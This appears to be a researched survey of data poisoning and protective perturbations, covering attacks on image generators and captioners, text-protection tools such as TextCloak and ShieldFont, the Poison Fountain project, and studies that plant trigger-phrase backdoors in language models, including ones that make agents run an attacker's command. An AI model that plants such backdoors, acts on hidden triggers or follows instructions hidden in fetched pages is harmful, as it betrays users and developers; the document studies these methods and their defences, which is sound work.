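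Filters that select attractive pictures remove few perturbed images. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) set such a filter to discard 5% of clean pictures, and it discarded 6% of perturbed ones. The perturbations, which were not Nightshade's, were fairly strong, with a budget of 16/255. Doubling the budget did not make the filter effective.

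### Machine-written captions

The same team surveyed 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2024. Of the ten with usable documentation, every model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 was trained on machine-written captions, and only OpenAI and Google used captioning models that the public could not download.

Replacing images' captions with machine-generated ones defeats poisoning that relies only on wrong captions, but it weakened Nightshade only slightly when Shan and colleagues tested it with the captioning model BLIP. Wu and colleagues also expect recaptioning to leave Nightshade's poison unaffected.

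Recaptioning may even help some people who poison their images. If an illustrator posts a picture of a dog titled "Sunday morning", the title gives a scraper no useful word, but the captioning model supplies "dog". However, long modern captions dilute the poison, so tests that use BLIP, a 2022 model that writes short captions, favour Nightshade in this respect.

Automatic captioning affects rare names most. A captioner usually can't tell who painted a picture by a little-known artist, so the artist's name disappears from the training text, and the dozen poisoned pictures in the table above are no longer linked to it. The model is also less likely to learn the name, which gives the artist some protection against imitation.

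### Making the captioner describe the wrong thing

Wu and colleagues turned the captioner itself into the target. Suppose a protector wants prompts for "cat" to produce statues. They take a photograph of a statue and perturb it until the captioning model describes a cat. The trainer's own software then pairs the statue with a caption about a cat, which is dirty-label poison that nobody had to write. The method, called adversarial mislabelling poison or AMP, solves

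minimise over δ: D(φ(x_statue + δ), φ(x_cat)), with no colour value changing by more than 16/255

Here φ is the captioner's feature extractor and x_cat is an ordinary photograph of a cat. The formula is close to Nightshade's, but the perturbation has to mislead the captioner instead of the generator.

The team counted a picture as mislabelled if its caption named the cat, omitted the statue and matched the cat photograph better according to CLIP. Against three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, AMP succeeded on 71% to 73% of LAION-Aesthetic pictures. It succeeded on 89% to 93% of a set of detailed photographs, which offer more places to hide a perturbation. Asking CogVLM for a short or a very detailed caption made almost no difference to the success rate.

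The next table shows how often the poisoned generators failed to draw the requested concept. An unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1 fails about 9% of the time by this measure.

| Generator | Poison in the training data | AMP | Ordinary mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned | 3,125 of 12,500 pairs | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL, fine-tuned | 3,125 of 12,500 pairs | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX, fine-tuned | 3,125 of 12,500 pairs | 99% | 100% |
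| Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch | 12,500 of about 500,000 pairs | 97% | Not reported |

The poison covered 25 concepts, with 125 samples each in the fine-tuning tests. Stable Diffusion 2.1 still failed 58% of the time with 25 samples per concept, and 82% of the time with 50. However, poison made up a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main test, and every sample had already caused the captioner to produce a wrong caption. At a success rate of 72%, a protector would have to publish about 174 pictures per concept to get 125 that do this.

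### Countermeasures against mislabelling

Simple measures stopped the basic version of AMP. The trainer can compress a copy of each picture before captioning it, then train on the original, and can also use CLIP to discard pictures whose captions match them poorly. Wu and colleagues then redesigned the perturbation to survive JPEG compression and score well with CLIP.

| Countermeasure | What the figure measures | Basic AMP | Redesigned AMP |
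|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before captioning | Pictures still mislabelled | 0% | 89% |
| Blurring before captioning | Pictures still mislabelled | 11% | 42% |
| Adding noise before captioning | Pictures still mislabelled | 26% | 63% |
| Discarding badly matched captions | Poison removed, with 5% of clean pairs | 100% | 6% |

The redesigned version assumes that the protector knows every detail of the trainer's countermeasures, including the parameters of the model that scores the captions. An artist who posts a picture today doesn't know these details about a pipeline that someone may build next year.

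A stronger option is to purify the images with DiffPure, which reduced mislabelling to 1.7% but also damaged the pictures. Captions written from the purified pictures fitted the originals less well, with the average CLIP score falling from 0.31 to 0.24. A trainer who used a common cut-off of 0.2 would discard over a quarter of the dataset. Purifying 50,000 images also took more than 26 days on one graphics card. These drawbacks may be specific to DiffPure, which relied on a model trained only on ImageNet. Newer image editors generally purified pictures better in the tests by Pleimling and colleagues.

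Nvidia's SANA pipeline runs several captioners on each picture and picks one caption at random, favouring those with a high CLIP score. When a version with three captioners always chose the highest-scoring caption, 99% of the perturbed pictures got a wrong caption, because the redesigned AMP had raised the wrong caption's score. With more randomness, 38% got a wrong caption, but the generator still failed on 60% of requests.

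A captioner that the protector can't download is harder to fool. Perturbations computed on one captioner fooled others less than 1% of the time. Computing them on eight image encoders together raised the success rate to 73% for LLaVA and 81% for BLIP-3, but only 19% for CogVLM, whose encoder differs more from those eight. The same images fooled Microsoft's commercial captioning service 42% of the time and Google's 45%. Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on 82% of requests after fine-tuning on 125 images per concept that had fooled Microsoft's service, and on 73% after fine-tuning on the same number that had fooled Google's.

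Although these perturbations were not designed to withstand JPEG compression or the CLIP filter, 77% still worked after compression, and the filter caught only 13%. But the eight encoders all belong to CLIP-type models, so a different kind of checker, perhaps like the one in LLaDA-Image's pipeline, might catch more.

Microsoft responded to the disclosure by saying that the work has no security impact. The Chicago team has published code for the basic attack and plans a separate tool for artists, called Hemlock. AMP has a drawback for artists because the generator still learns from an accurate picture of the statue, though under the wrong name.

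### Transformers and new autoencoders

AMP worked on FLUX, whose denoiser is a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net, because a wrong caption is wrong regardless of which generator is trained on it. Nightshade's perturbation, by contrast, has to produce misleading features in the particular network that the trainer uses.

The Chicago laboratory itself has grown more cautious about whether poison transfers between models. Nightshade transferred well in its original tests, but only between models with U-Net denoisers. The AMP paper, which shares several researchers with the Nightshade paper, says clean-label poison computed for one model is "likely to have low impact on other models".

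*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) directly tests Nightshade against a modified Stable Diffusion encoder. The team retrained the encoder on 100,000 pictures so that a perturbed picture would produce nearly the same latent as the original. They left the decoder unchanged and kept the latents of clean pictures close to those from the old encoder, so that existing denoisers would still work with the new one.

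They then fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 LAION-Aesthetic images, varying the share poisoned with Nightshade. With the ordinary encoder, the attack succeeded even at low shares. With the hardened encoder, its success rate stayed low, even when 100 samples carried clearly visible perturbations of up to 15/255. For example, a prompt for a cake still produced a cake, although the poison was meant to make the model produce a car.

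Hardening the encoder is a more serious threat to Nightshade than purification, because the trainer does it once and each picture then takes no more computation to process than before. Lee and colleagues also found that the hardened encoder reconstructed pictures slightly better on most measures. Their evidence about newly generated pictures is weaker. They trained a small diffusion transformer briefly with each encoder, and both versions scored an FID of about 91, so the comparison is a poor guide to a commercial product. A protector who recomputed the poison on the hardened encoder would also be harder to defend against.

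*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) reports that another method, CAT, neutralises existing protective perturbations by adding small adapters to the autoencoder. The paper concludes that protection applied by an image's owner guarantees little against someone who controls the model's weights, and a company training its own generator always controls them.

Commercial developers have often replaced their encoders, so a perturbation aimed at Stable Diffusion's features may not work on their models, even though most developers have probably not hardened their encoders on purpose.

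Perturbations can work against newer model designs when they are computed specifically for them. *BlurGuard* computed perturbations for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and they outperformed older protections on nearly every measure after seven kinds of purification. The test involved editing protected images, which doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't show that poison would survive training.

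Even in editing, protection has lagged behind the models. *Copying As Defense* (2026) identifies only one earlier protection designed for the current class of editing models, which process the picture, the instruction and the output together in a transformer. *DiE-VL* (2026) finds existing defences ineffective when one protected picture has to withstand both a change of editing model and the usual processing on sharing sites. A poisoned picture on the open web has to withstand much the same two things. Research on style protection also still relies on old models. Kang and colleagues ran their main benchmark, published in November 2026, on Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 2022.

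Autoregressive generators differ even more from the models Nightshade's developers tested. Many of them turn a picture into a sequence of codes from a fixed list and learn to predict each code from those before it. Rounding each patch to the nearest code could erase a faint perturbation completely, or magnify one that pushes a patch just past the boundary between two codes. Shan et al. and Lee et al. tested Nightshade only on diffusion models, so it is unknown which effect would dominate.

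### The lack of reported damage

Almost three years after Nightshade's release, there appears to be no publicly documented case of it harming a released generator. The home page for Glaze, run by the same laboratory, lists new versions and an award but no damaged model. An early Capacity Media article, *University of Chicago researchers unleash AI poison*, quoted a remark that poisoning of modern models had not yet appeared in the wild but "could be just a matter of time". Zhang and colleagues find that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks remains scarce for protective perturbations in general.

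Developers have said very little about this. MIT Technology Review, reporting for *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, asked Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI how they might respond to Nightshade, and none of them replied.

This silence is stronger evidence that no damage has occurred if the public would probably have heard about it. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Nightshade has spoiled some company's training run. If such an event had a 90% chance of becoming known, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to 9%. If it had a 10% chance of becoming known, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

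The second case seems more likely. A company tests a model before release and would notice if requests for dogs produced cats. It could then return to an earlier copy, drop the suspect data and train again, and it would have no reason to tell anyone. It could also use pictures it had stored before January 2024, when Nightshade became available. A dataset that lists only web addresses is less safe, because an owner can replace the file at an old address before the trainer downloads it. But companies would be equally silent if their filters caught the poison, if it failed to affect newer encoders, or if there was never enough of it.

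If a popular generator had kept drawing the wrong animal for a common word, millions of users would have seen it, so the lack of reports suggests that this particular failure hasn't happened.

Milder damage would be much harder to attribute to Nightshade, because generators make mistakes for many reasons and a picture of a six-legged dog doesn't show what caused the error. *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (Wright, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* by two researchers who compared generated pictures with counterfactual versions. They concluded that nobody can draw a direct causal link between a diffusion model's output and one particular work in its training data. Poison acts through many pictures at once, though, so a company with the full dataset could still retrain without the suspect ones and compare the results, which an artist outside the company can't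 do.

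## Protecting text and poisoning language models

Writers and website owners object to the same scraping as illustrators, but changes to text are much harder to hide. A protector can shift every colour value in a picture by 8 steps out of 255, and few viewers will notice. Text can't be changed so slightly, because even the closest substitute for "love" is a different word, which readers will see.

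*Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) describes two problems with perturbing text. Changing one word can make a sentence meaningless, as when "I love you" becomes "I the you". And the programs that compute perturbations for images rely on many tiny adjustments, which are impossible in text because there are no intermediate values between one word and another. A trainer can also easily have a language model paraphrase a protected text, so the protection has to survive paraphrasing, much as Glaze's has to survive purification.

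### Word swaps and label hints

Li and colleagues adapted error-minimising noise, which makes data so easy to fit that a model learns little from it. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Their program works out how the model's error would respond to small changes in those numbers, and uses this to rank possible substitutes:

estimated change in error ≈ (e_s − e_w) · ∇L

Here e_w and e_s are the numbers for the original word and the substitute, and ∇L is the direction in which the error L rises fastest. The program picks a substitute with a low value and changes only one word per text.

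Researchers computed word swaps for film reviews, news articles and passages with questions about them, using networks with under four million weights. Models trained on the altered texts did badly on ordinary ones, but some swaps were conspicuous. In one review, praise for a film's "humor and lightness" became praise for its "humor and commander-in-chief". Finding the swaps for 3,200 news articles also took about four hours.

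In the most effective set of swaps, five words made up over 90% of the substitutions in each news category. The search had produced shortcuts, words that appear with only one label. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the search and inserted "label hints", a fixed symbol for each label, such as an exclamation mark after every positive review and an at sign after every negative one.

The hints also worked on BERT, a pre-trained language model with 110 million weights. When every training article in the "World" category carried the same extra letter, the fine-tuned model correctly classified only 1.5% of World articles without the letter, but 93% of articles in other categories. In another test, 95% of the film reviews carried hints. Adding these reviews to the clean 5% raised accuracy by one percentage point, compared with six points when the same reviews had no hints.

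Li and colleagues did not test paraphrasing, which would probably remove a stray "@". Deleting the final punctuation mark would also be enough to remove it. The hints also work only if many people agree on a symbol and the trainer sorts texts into the categories those people had in mind.

### RegText's rare words

RegText needs no surrogate model. Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, score each word w in a labelled dataset by

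score(w, y) = log₂ [ p(w, y)^k / (p(w) · p(y)) ] − λ · log₂(1 + F_w)

The first term is high when w tends to occur with the label y, and the exponent k keeps it from favouring words that occur only once. The second term penalises common words, where F_w is the number of times w occurs and λ is the weight of the penalty. In film reviews, "good" often appears with positive labels but is too common to score well. A director's name such as "Nolan" is rarer and has little to do with whether a film is good, so it is a suitable false cue. RegText inserts the highest-scoring words at random places in the text without changing the author's own words.

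Java and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on the results. The table shows some of the models' scores on clean test data, in per cent.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on clean text | Fine-tuned on RegText |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, film reviews | 91.6 | 97.8 | 87.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, film reviews | 94.7 | 97.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, film reviews | 72.9 | 96.7 | 82.0 |
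| Llama 3.1 8B, news topics | 34.5 | 91.0 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B, mixed positive-or-negative tasks | 15.4 | 66.1 | 57.9 |

On film reviews, five of the six models did worse after fine-tuning than before it. However, the choice of words matters less than the formula suggests. On the mixed tasks, Llama 3.1 8B gained 31.3 points from clean text, 12.5 from RegText, and 20.3 from text with random words inserted in the same places, so random words alone caused more than half of the reduction.

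The closest test to paraphrasing replaced some words with synonyms, swapped or added others, and introduced spelling mistakes. These changes raised Llama's gain from training on RegText-protected text from 12.5 to 18.5 points, compared with 29.4 for clean text changed in the same way. Even crude rewording therefore recovered part of the gain that RegText had removed. A full paraphrase would probably recover more, because it would be likely to remove words that don't belong in the sentence.

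### TextCloak

Word swaps, label hints and RegText all attach a false cue to a label, but most data now used to train language models has no labels. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied Li and colleagues' word swaps and RegText to reasoning, programming and medical questions. Each lowered Qwen3-8B's score by less than two points on average. Adding five random tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of each question lowered it by 2.7 points.

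TextCloak, published in July 2026, trains a language model to do the rewriting. The rewriter receives a batch of questions with their answers and produces four alternative versions of the questions, leaving the answers unchanged. For each version, the program gives a fresh copy of a surrogate model one step of fine-tuning and then measures the surrogate's error on a few clean questions. Each version earns

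reward = error on clean questions − penalty for changed meaning − penalty for unnatural wording

The penalties apply only when automatic scores for similarity or fluency fall below a threshold. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewriter more likely to produce versions like those that scored above their group's average. In one maths problem, the trained rewriter inserted the phrase "After locating the other endpoint", which a reader would take for part of the question.

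The next table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B on clean test questions, in per cent.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on clean text | Fine-tuned on TextCloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
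| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 51.7 |

The average loss of 17.7 points comes mostly from two tasks. On maths and reading, Qwen3-8B kept much of what it would have gained from clean text. It was also the surrogate used to train the rewriter, which favours the protector. The effect on other models varied widely. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 86.2% to 57.2% on school science, whereas Mistral 7B fell only from 77.6% to 76.3% on reading.

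Some of the drop in accuracy may come from badly formatted answers rather than missing knowledge. Before fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B scored 21.6% on the four-option science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to answer in the required format. Fine-tuning seems to teach the format as well as the subject, and TextCloak could be disrupting either.

TextCloak is the only one of these three methods whose developers tested it against paraphrasing. They report that the protection generally held, and that adversarial training was the most effective countermeasure they tried. Paraphrasing can also weaken the trainer's own model. When the team simply paraphrased the text with their rewriter model, before training it for TextCloak, Qwen3-8B scored 81.8% on science after fine-tuning instead of 91.9%.

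The most surprising results come from mixing protected and clean data. With image classifiers, leaving a fifth of the dataset clean restores most of the accuracy. But when Zhao and colleagues mixed 20% protected science questions with 80% clean questions from a similar dataset, accuracy still fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. It fell to 49.2% even when the clean questions came from the same dataset. If other groups can reproduce this, text protection would need far less cooperation among authors than image protection does. So far, the evidence comes from tests with 1,000 examples each.

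All of these results come from small sets of questions and answers, with at most 1,200 examples each. A publisher of exam questions could use TextCloak as it stands. Training the rewriter takes between 1.5 and 20 hours on a data-centre graphics card, after which each question takes under two seconds, and raters found the results almost as natural as the originals. The tests don't cover a novel or a blog that enters pre-training along with billions of other pages. A poet would also object to software that rewords the poem. *ExpShield* (Liu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) aims only to reduce a model's memorisation of a web text while keeping the text readable, which may suit such authors better.

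### Two hundred and fifty documents and a trigger phrase

Other people want to affect the whole model, as Nightshade does with image generators. They often cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. They aimed to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish only after the trigger.

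The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or one in every 620,000 tokens of the largest model's training data.

Nightshade, by contrast, needed more poison as the number of clean pictures of the concept grew. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. Another likely reason for the difference is that no clean document contains the trigger, so the rest of the training data can't counteract the poison as clean pictures of dogs counteract Nightshade's.

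For the same reason, the result doesn't show that 250 pages make a model worse in ordinary use. The researchers designed the attack to leave the model's other behaviour intact, and the models still wrote coherent text when the prompt didn't contain the trigger phrase. Someone who wants a model to write worse code for everybody has to outweigh all the good code in the training data, and the experiment didn't test how many pages that would take.

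Later work supports this distinction. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. That is roughly 240 times as much poison as in the 250 documents. Yet the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, so this volume of poison did not in itself hurt performance. The poison was designed to create a backdoor, however, and the same amount of text written to damage a model might still do more harm.

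### Replications and limits

Hu and colleagues' 2026 backdoor was more ambitious than one that produces gibberish. It was meant to make an agent, a model that operates a computer, run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. *SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant hidden tool calls, in 161 runs on one model. Its results support Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, although more examples were needed.

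| Test | Training | Amount of poison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training, up to 13 billion weights | 100 documents | No backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training, up to 13 billion weights | 250 documents | Backdoor at every size |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning, 4 billion weights | Fewer than 750 examples | No backdoor, even at high shares |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning, 4 billion weights | About 1,000 examples | Backdoor common |
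| Hu and colleagues | Pre-training and clean post-training, 4 billion weights | 0.0005% of tokens | Success rate still above zero |
| Hu and colleagues | Pre-training and clean post-training, 4 billion weights | 0.1% of tokens | 92.7% success |

The last figure is for a trigger that occurs naturally in file names, and it counts a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate was 10.5%. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour under one kind of training, and more complex behaviour appears to need more poison to work reliably.

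A backdoor also has to survive what developers do after pre-training to turn the raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this, though they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Other evidence is mixed. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), an earlier study found that three of four kinds of attack persisted when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poison, and that the gibberish attack persisted at 0.001%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, training on clean human-preference data switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

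### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a group of AI industry insiders launched Poison Fountain, which asks website operators to add links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned data. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, says the data consists of code with hard-to-detect logic errors and that five people are involved in the project.

Poison Fountain draws on the 250-document result. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* misreads that research as showing that a few malicious documents suffice to "degrade model quality". Souly and colleagues planted a response to a phrase that nobody uses, so their documents did not have to compete with correct material. Poison Fountain's faulty code has no such trigger, and has to compete with the enormous amount of correct material that models see on the same subject.

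A trainer can keep the code out in several ways. If many sites serve the same file, removing duplicates will discard all but one copy. The trainer can also block the project's address. Code that looks right but contains a logic error would pass a syntax check but fail a test of what it does, and developers who train models on programming tasks already run such tests.

Gergely Nagy, who writes as algernon and develops a rival tool, raised the problem of repetition within days. In a forum comment, algernon (2026) called the project a "terribly ineffective, useless piece of nothing". The project's instructions are to cache its responses, and algernon doubts that serving one cached file to crawlers millions of times could poison anything.

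Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on a model. Its harm to other people depends on how a site operator sets it up. A search engine that follows the links may index broken code under the site's name, and a programmer may then copy it. If the operator hides a link from sight but not from assistive software, a blind visitor may follow it to a page of faulty code with no explanation.

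### Endless pages for crawlers

Crawler traps, or tarpits, are an older idea. Programs such as Nepenthes generate endless linked pages, so crawlers that ignore a site's rules keep fetching worthless text. Nagy's trap, Iocaine, is aimed more at poisoning models trained on the text. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers that ignore robots.txt* reports Nagy's estimate that Iocaine eliminated about 94% of the bot traffic to his site. AI crawlers had previously used nearly all of his server's bandwidth.

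That is good evidence, though from only one site, that a trap can reduce the load on a server, but it doesn't show that the text harms a model. A crawler can limit how many pages it takes from one site, and text-quality filters exist largely to remove the sort of babble that traps produce.

Those filters do make mistakes. FineWeb-Edu, a well-known filter for pre-training text, scores how educational a page looks, and style affects the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found that reformatting documents to resemble Wikipedia articles would reverse the filter's decision for about 7% of them, from reject to accept. A trap that generated pages in that style might get more of them through, but it would still be adding them to a corpus of billions of pages.

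The main risk of these traps is to a site's visibility in search engines. LWN, a Linux news site, warns that traps may also catch legitimate search-engine crawlers, which normally follow a site's rules for crawlers. An operator can use those rules to keep such crawlers out of the trap, but one mistake in them could make the site lose its place in search results. Traps affect screen-reader users only if their software can read a link to the trap.

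### ShieldFont and text that readers never see

ShieldFont is the most developed of the tools for ordinary publishers. The Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype released it for free in July 2026. Most scrapers read a page's HTML code rather than the letters people see on the screen, so ShieldFont works by having the wrong words in the HTML and drawing the right ones in their place. It does this with a font feature that normally substitutes one letter shape for another.

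ShieldFont changes about a quarter of the words in a passage. According to TechSpot, its designers sorted words into roughly 250 pools, so that a plural noun replaces another plural noun and a past-tense verb another past-tense verb. This is meant to keep sentences grammatical, because filters discard obvious nonsense. The results are uneven. In ShieldFont's *Live demo*, a fictional blogger's page gives crawlers the plausible sentence "I have reviewed a public notebook for eleven years", but also a clause about "why I beefed microwaving that".

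In the designers' tests, only about one in ten passages that FineWeb-Edu had accepted still passed after shielding. The tests also found that 55.8% of shielded passages no longer made the original factual claim.

Based on these figures, ShieldFont seems to work mainly by getting text thrown away. If the two effects are independent, about six of every 100 accepted passages would reach a training set with a false claim, about four would reach it with the claim intact, and the filter would discard the other 90. That is a good result for an author who wants to stay out of AI training, at least against trainers who use this filter, but a poor one for anyone who hopes to damage a model. The designers did not train a model on shielded text, so the effect of the surviving passages is unknown.

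A determined scraper can get around ShieldFont. It can take a screenshot and use text recognition to recover what a human reader sees, or it can read the substitutions from the font file. Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* quotes the makers as saying that ShieldFont is "not unbreakable", and that someone who targets one site could reverse its mapping. Publishers can create a private mapping so that one decoder doesn't work on every site. But every visitor's browser has to download the font, which always contains the mapping.

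Taking screenshots is cheap for a scraper that wants one newspaper's archive, but it would be expensive for a company that crawls billions of pages. That company could detect the font and decode only the pages that use it, which would not be expensive. The demo has an option to show what a crawler could match on to detect the font.

Sans AI, a newer font, uses the same difference between the displayed text and the underlying code. Foley (2026), in *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots*, says it resembles Courier and turns into nonsense when scraped.

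### What the font costs readers and search engines

Screen readers also work from the code, so by default they would read the false words aloud to blind users. A beta feature in ShieldFont hides the block from screen readers and offers a button that uncovers the real text, but the button requires JavaScript. The demo also warns people who use a translator or their own font, as many people with dyslexia or poor sight do. If the font fails to load, the page replaces the decoy words with a notice.

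That is a reasonable fix, but it adds a step for disabled readers and leaves the page unchanged for everyone else. It also weakens the protection, because a scraper that runs JavaScript could press the button too.

A search engine that indexes the HTML will list the page under words its author never wrote. *ShieldFont* (Dobler, 2026) treats the effect on search as one of the font's main drawbacks. A news site that depends on search traffic could lose more from this than from scraping, while a writer whose readers subscribe directly might not care. A publisher can shield only some paragraphs and leave the headline and summary unshielded.

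In a post on protecting his own site, the web writer Eric Bailey asks for "a Nightshade for text" that doesn't interfere with screen readers, RSS readers or browsers' reading modes. His idea was an instruction, hidden from people and assistive software, that would make a language model waste computing time. This would work, if at all, only on a model that reads the page while answering a user, because in training the instruction would be just one more sentence to learn from.

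People often confuse those two situations. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a false article ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. A large model can't be trained on a new page that quickly, so the chatbots almost certainly found the article through live search rather than in their training data, as the title implies.

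Live search makes ShieldFont's decoys riskier than their small effect on training would suggest. An assistant that fetches a shielded page to answer a question may read the HTML, repeat the altered claim within minutes and attribute it to the publisher. This hardly matters for a short story, but an altered page about medicine doses could hurt someone who had nothing to do with scraping.

### The dispute over damaging shared models

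People who poison text disagree about why they do it. ShieldFont's founders say it "is not an anti-AI project" and that they oppose treating publication as consent. In their white paper, quoted in Ars Technica's *The web’s newest weapon against AI scrapers is a font* (2026), they call the font "a practical opt-out" that also disrupts the data collected by scrapers that ignore it. They want scrapers to face consequences for taking content without asking.

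Poison Fountain's organisers go further and see AI itself as the danger. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one participant reads the project as a kind of copy protection that gives real data to companies that pay and poisoned data to those that steal. Another replies that this isn't on the project's own page, which presents AI simply as a threat to push back against. A third accepts that aim and argues that making AI worse for a while would allow time for other action.

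The copy-protection argument only works if a company can avoid the poison by paying or by respecting a refusal. ShieldFont comes close to meeting this condition, since a crawler that follows robots.txt never collects the decoys. Poison Fountain could meet it too if operators placed its links only where such crawlers don't go. But people who run a project to weaken AI in general have no reason to spare companies that pay or respect refusals.

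Critics of poisoning projects have different objections. One person quoted in the forum discussion sees no way that poisoning would make the leading developers give up. Nagy criticises Poison Fountain's competence but not its purpose, since Iocaine also aims to poison models. Security researchers such as Souly and colleagues treat poisoned training data as an attack whatever the motive, and call for better defences. Hu and colleagues' results show why, because a criminal can use the same open web as a protester to reach a model's training data and teach an agent to run hostile commands.

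If faulty code did get into a model, it would harm the programmers who ask the model for help and the people who use their software. Large companies can afford to test code and filter text several times. University groups and small developers often rely on public datasets that someone else has filtered once, so their models would probably take in more poisoned data, although they do much less of the scraping.

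ShieldFont's measurements suggest that most of this harm is avoidable. An author who wants only to keep their words out of training could put gibberish in the page's HTML and use a font that displays it as the real text. Filters would discard nearly all of the gibberish, and an assistant that fetched the page would probably recognise that it couldn't read the text. Fluent decoys protect the author's words no better, and they make a model more likely to tell someone something false.

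## Why the protector moves first, and whether imperfect protection still deters

A protector has to choose a perturbation before publishing a picture. The trainer chooses a training method afterwards, perhaps years later, and can take the perturbation into account. Researchers first worked out the consequences in a dispute over face recognition that began before artists had such tools.

### Fawkes and the face-recognition services

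Fawkes came from the Chicago laboratory that later made Glaze and Nightshade. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) designed it in response to companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion online photographs to identify people without their consent. It was meant to alter the photographs a person posts so that a model trained on them would fail to recognise that person in unaltered photographs, such as those from a street camera.

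To protect a user called Alice, Fawkes searches a public collection of faces for someone whose features are very different from hers. It then solves

minimise over δ: D(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), subject to size(δ) < ρ

Here x is Alice's photograph, x_T is a photograph of the other person, Φ is the feature extractor and ρ limits the visible change. A model trained on the altered photographs connects Alice's name with the wrong features, so to that model an unaltered photograph of her looks more like somebody else. Nightshade's objective has almost the same form.

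This worked every time when the user and the trainer had the same feature extractor. When the extractors differed, it still worked at least 95% of the time, provided the user's extractor had been adversarially trained. Shan and colleagues also uploaded 50 altered photographs of one of the researchers to three commercial services, then tested the services on 32 unaltered ones. Perturbations from the adversarially trained extractor defeated all three services every time. Those from an ordinary extractor always worked on Microsoft's service, but only 34% of the time on Amazon's and never on the one run by Face++, a Chinese company.

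Protection fell below 39% when unaltered photographs made up more than 15% of the user's pictures in the training set. Shan and colleagues proposed a second account under another name, with pictures altered to resemble the real user in feature space. This kept protection above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's own photographs were unaltered.

The developers did not expect Fawkes to be future-proof. Ben Zhao, one of them, told UChicago CS that he expected "short term countermeasures" but a significant long-term role for such tools. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, the team soon reported, in early 2021, that Microsoft's service showed signs of training against Fawkes. The team updated the tool, but the update could help only with photographs that people had not yet posted.

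### Training on the tool's output, or waiting

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest as a game in rounds. In each round, users alter and post new photographs, and the trainer collects them. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but the trainer keeps every photograph it has collected. If the trainer finds a method in round ten that resists the perturbations of round three, it can train on the photographs from the first three rounds and ignore the rest. A perturbation therefore has to defeat every later method for as long as the person's face stays recognisable.

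They tested this with Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, they altered all of one celebrity's training photographs. A standard model then misidentified that person 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people whose photographs were unaltered, so the tools worked against a trainer who took no countermeasures.

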